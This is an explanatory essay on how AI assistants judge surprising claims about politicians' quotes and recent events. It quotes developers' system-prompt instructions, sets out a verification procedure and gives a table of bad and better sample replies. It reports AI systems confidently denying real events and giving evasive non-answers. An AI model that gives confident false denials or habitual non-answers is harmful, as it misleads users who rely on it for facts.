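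The harm from a wrong answer can depend on the user's purpose. A reporter about to publish the senator's quote needs more certainty than someone settling an argument with a friend. The harm also depends on how long the error lasts. If an assistant wrongly denies a famous event, the user can easily correct the mistake by reading the next day's news, but nobody may ever correct a wrong denial of an obscure quote from the 1970s.

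### What developers tell their models

Anthropic instructs Claude to do something close to withholding judgement about recent events. It publishes some of the standing instructions it gives Claude before a conversation. The version dated 9 November 2026 in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) sets the model's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026 and states that "Claude neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". It also tells Claude to point users to web search when its information may be out of date.

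A model that followed this instruction would not have answered "That didn't happen" about Maduro. But it would also decline to comment on a fake confession that appeared after its cutoff, even an obvious one. The instruction also doesn't cover old quotes such as Biden's. A sentence in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, is more useful for those quotes: if Claude has no real basis for a fact, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing".

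The Opus 5 instructions also describe a real event that the model might otherwise deny. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with American export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. Opus 5 learned nothing about this in training, so Anthropic explains what happened and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison pointed to the passage as a way of preventing incorrect answers. It is a sensible fix for a single event, but a company can write such notices only for events it expects users to ask about.

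The November instructions tell Claude that, when asked about politicians, it should describe "what they have actually said and done, favorable or not", and treat every side the same way. An assistant would break that rule if it needed more evidence to believe one party's reversals than the other's. Both sets of instructions also tell Claude to avoid "persuasive content that attributes fictional quotes to real public figures", which should slightly reduce the number of fake quotes.

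These instructions are only part of what Claude receives. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes a version used in some chats with web search off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search on, where Claude could check a surprising claim.

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update to the Spec on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The distinction between false and unsupported is useful here. When a user asked why US forces had captured Maduro, ChatGPT had no support for the premise in its memory and treated it as false.

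In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions. It also counts "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as a way of steering users, so an assistant could not comply by declining every question about a politician's surprising remark. According to thezvi's outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version ranked "Do not lie" above "Express uncertainty", which was only a guideline, the lowest level of authority.

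By contrast, xAI told Grok that it had no strict knowledge cutoff, which encourages the mistake that Anthropic's wording guards against. Meta's generic reply about the Trump shooting shows that a company can also withhold judgement for too long.

### A procedure for checking a claim

An assistant that can search should work through these steps before it replies. The anti-nuclear senator's call for new reactors serves as the example.

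1. **Fix the date and the exact wording.** The assistant should work out when the senator supposedly spoke and whether that was after its cutoff. It should also treat the words and the change of position as separate claims. If the user has a link, the assistant should ask for it.
2. **Search for the words and for the event.** A search for the most distinctive phrase finds copies of the quote. A second search, for the senator's name with "reactors" and the month, can find reports that worded it differently or that debunk it. The assistant should check the date of each result.
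3. **Trace the earliest source.** The assistant should follow each page's links back until it reaches a recording, a transcript, a reporter who was present, or a post with no source at all. It should open the page and make sure that the quote is there.
4. **Count independent reports.** Pages that copied the same post count once, as an earlier section explained.
5. **Report three things separately.** The reply should state what the assistant knows, what it could not confirm, and what merely seems unlike the senator.

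Suppose that the searches find 11 pages. Ten lead back to one anonymous post, with a likelihood ratio of 30. The other is a local newspaper whose reporter was in the hall and quoted a sentence missing from the post. If the paper would run such a story 30% of the time when it was true and 0.1% of the time when it wasn't, its ratio is 300. With the original prior of 1 in 200:

1/199 × 30 × 300 ≈ 45, which is a probability of about 98%

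Without the newspaper, the ten copies would leave the claim's probability at 13%. Finding the eleventh page therefore matters much more to the procedure than counting the first ten.

For a trivial claim, one search is usually enough. If the assistant can't search, it can still establish the claim's date and wording, distinguish the three kinds of statement, and tell the user where to look. How much weight it should give to having no record of an event depends on whether it would have known about it (see the section on memory).

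### Good and bad replies

These sample replies assume that the assistant can't search and that its training data end in December 2025:

| Claim | Bad reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's appeal to Iranians | "That didn't happen. Trump has always opposed regime change, so you may have seen misinformation." | "I can't tell, because this would have happened after my information ends. It would go against most of what he had said before, although he did raise the idea in June 2025. If it's real, there should be a video and coverage from major news agencies." |
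| Zuckerberg's confession | "Zuckerberg said that he owns the future of billions of people because he controls their data." | "Almost certainly not. I know of no speech or interview where he said this, and it's the kind of admission that a critic would invent. I haven't been able to check where the clip came from." |
| Biden on Roosevelt | "I couldn't find any evidence that Biden said this." | "It could well be real. I don't remember the quote, but he spent 36 years in the Senate and I'd only know a fraction of what he said there. The official transcript would settle it. Even if he said it, thinking that Roosevelt had the right to propose this doesn't mean he supported it." |

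The bad replies about Trump and Biden copy ChatGPT's real mistakes about Maduro's capture and the Roosevelt quote. The better replies start with the assistant's best judgement and then name something the user could check.

With search, the reply about Trump could be much shorter: "Yes, he said it in a video on 28 February 2026. Two days later his defence secretary said this was not a regime-change war, so it's less clear how far the policy has changed." The assistant no longer needs Trump's old record to judge the claim, and would mention it only if the user wanted to know how surprising the appeal was.

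### Are such replies evasive?

A user who asks whether a quote is real wants a yes or no, and might reasonably think an assistant is dodging the question when it separates what is known from what is unconfirmed. Anthropic recognises this danger, and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "exceptionally helpful" as well as honest. hugobowne's summary, *Claude's Constitution*, lists avoiding "epistemic cowardice" as part of that honesty.

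A reply is evasive if it holds back a judgement that the assistant could give. "I can't verify this" is often evasive, because an assistant could say it about all three claims without looking at any of them. Better replies vary with the evidence. They are also riskier, because "almost certainly not" will sometimes be wrong and users can hold the assistant to it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the effect on readers. The headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues showed that an "unsure" verdict can make people more likely to believe a false story. Some participants may have taken the lack of a denial as a sign that the story was true. A reply that leans clearly one way and includes reasons might work better, but the experiment did not test one. Until somebody does, an assistant has good reason to save "I can't tell" for claims that seem about as likely to be true as false, and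 to open with "probably" or "probably not" for the rest.

An assistant can also hedge out of habit. If it has found the senator's speech on the senator's own website, it should confirm the quote and link to the speech. Adding that the quote seems out of character would only invite the user to doubt something the assistant has already verified.
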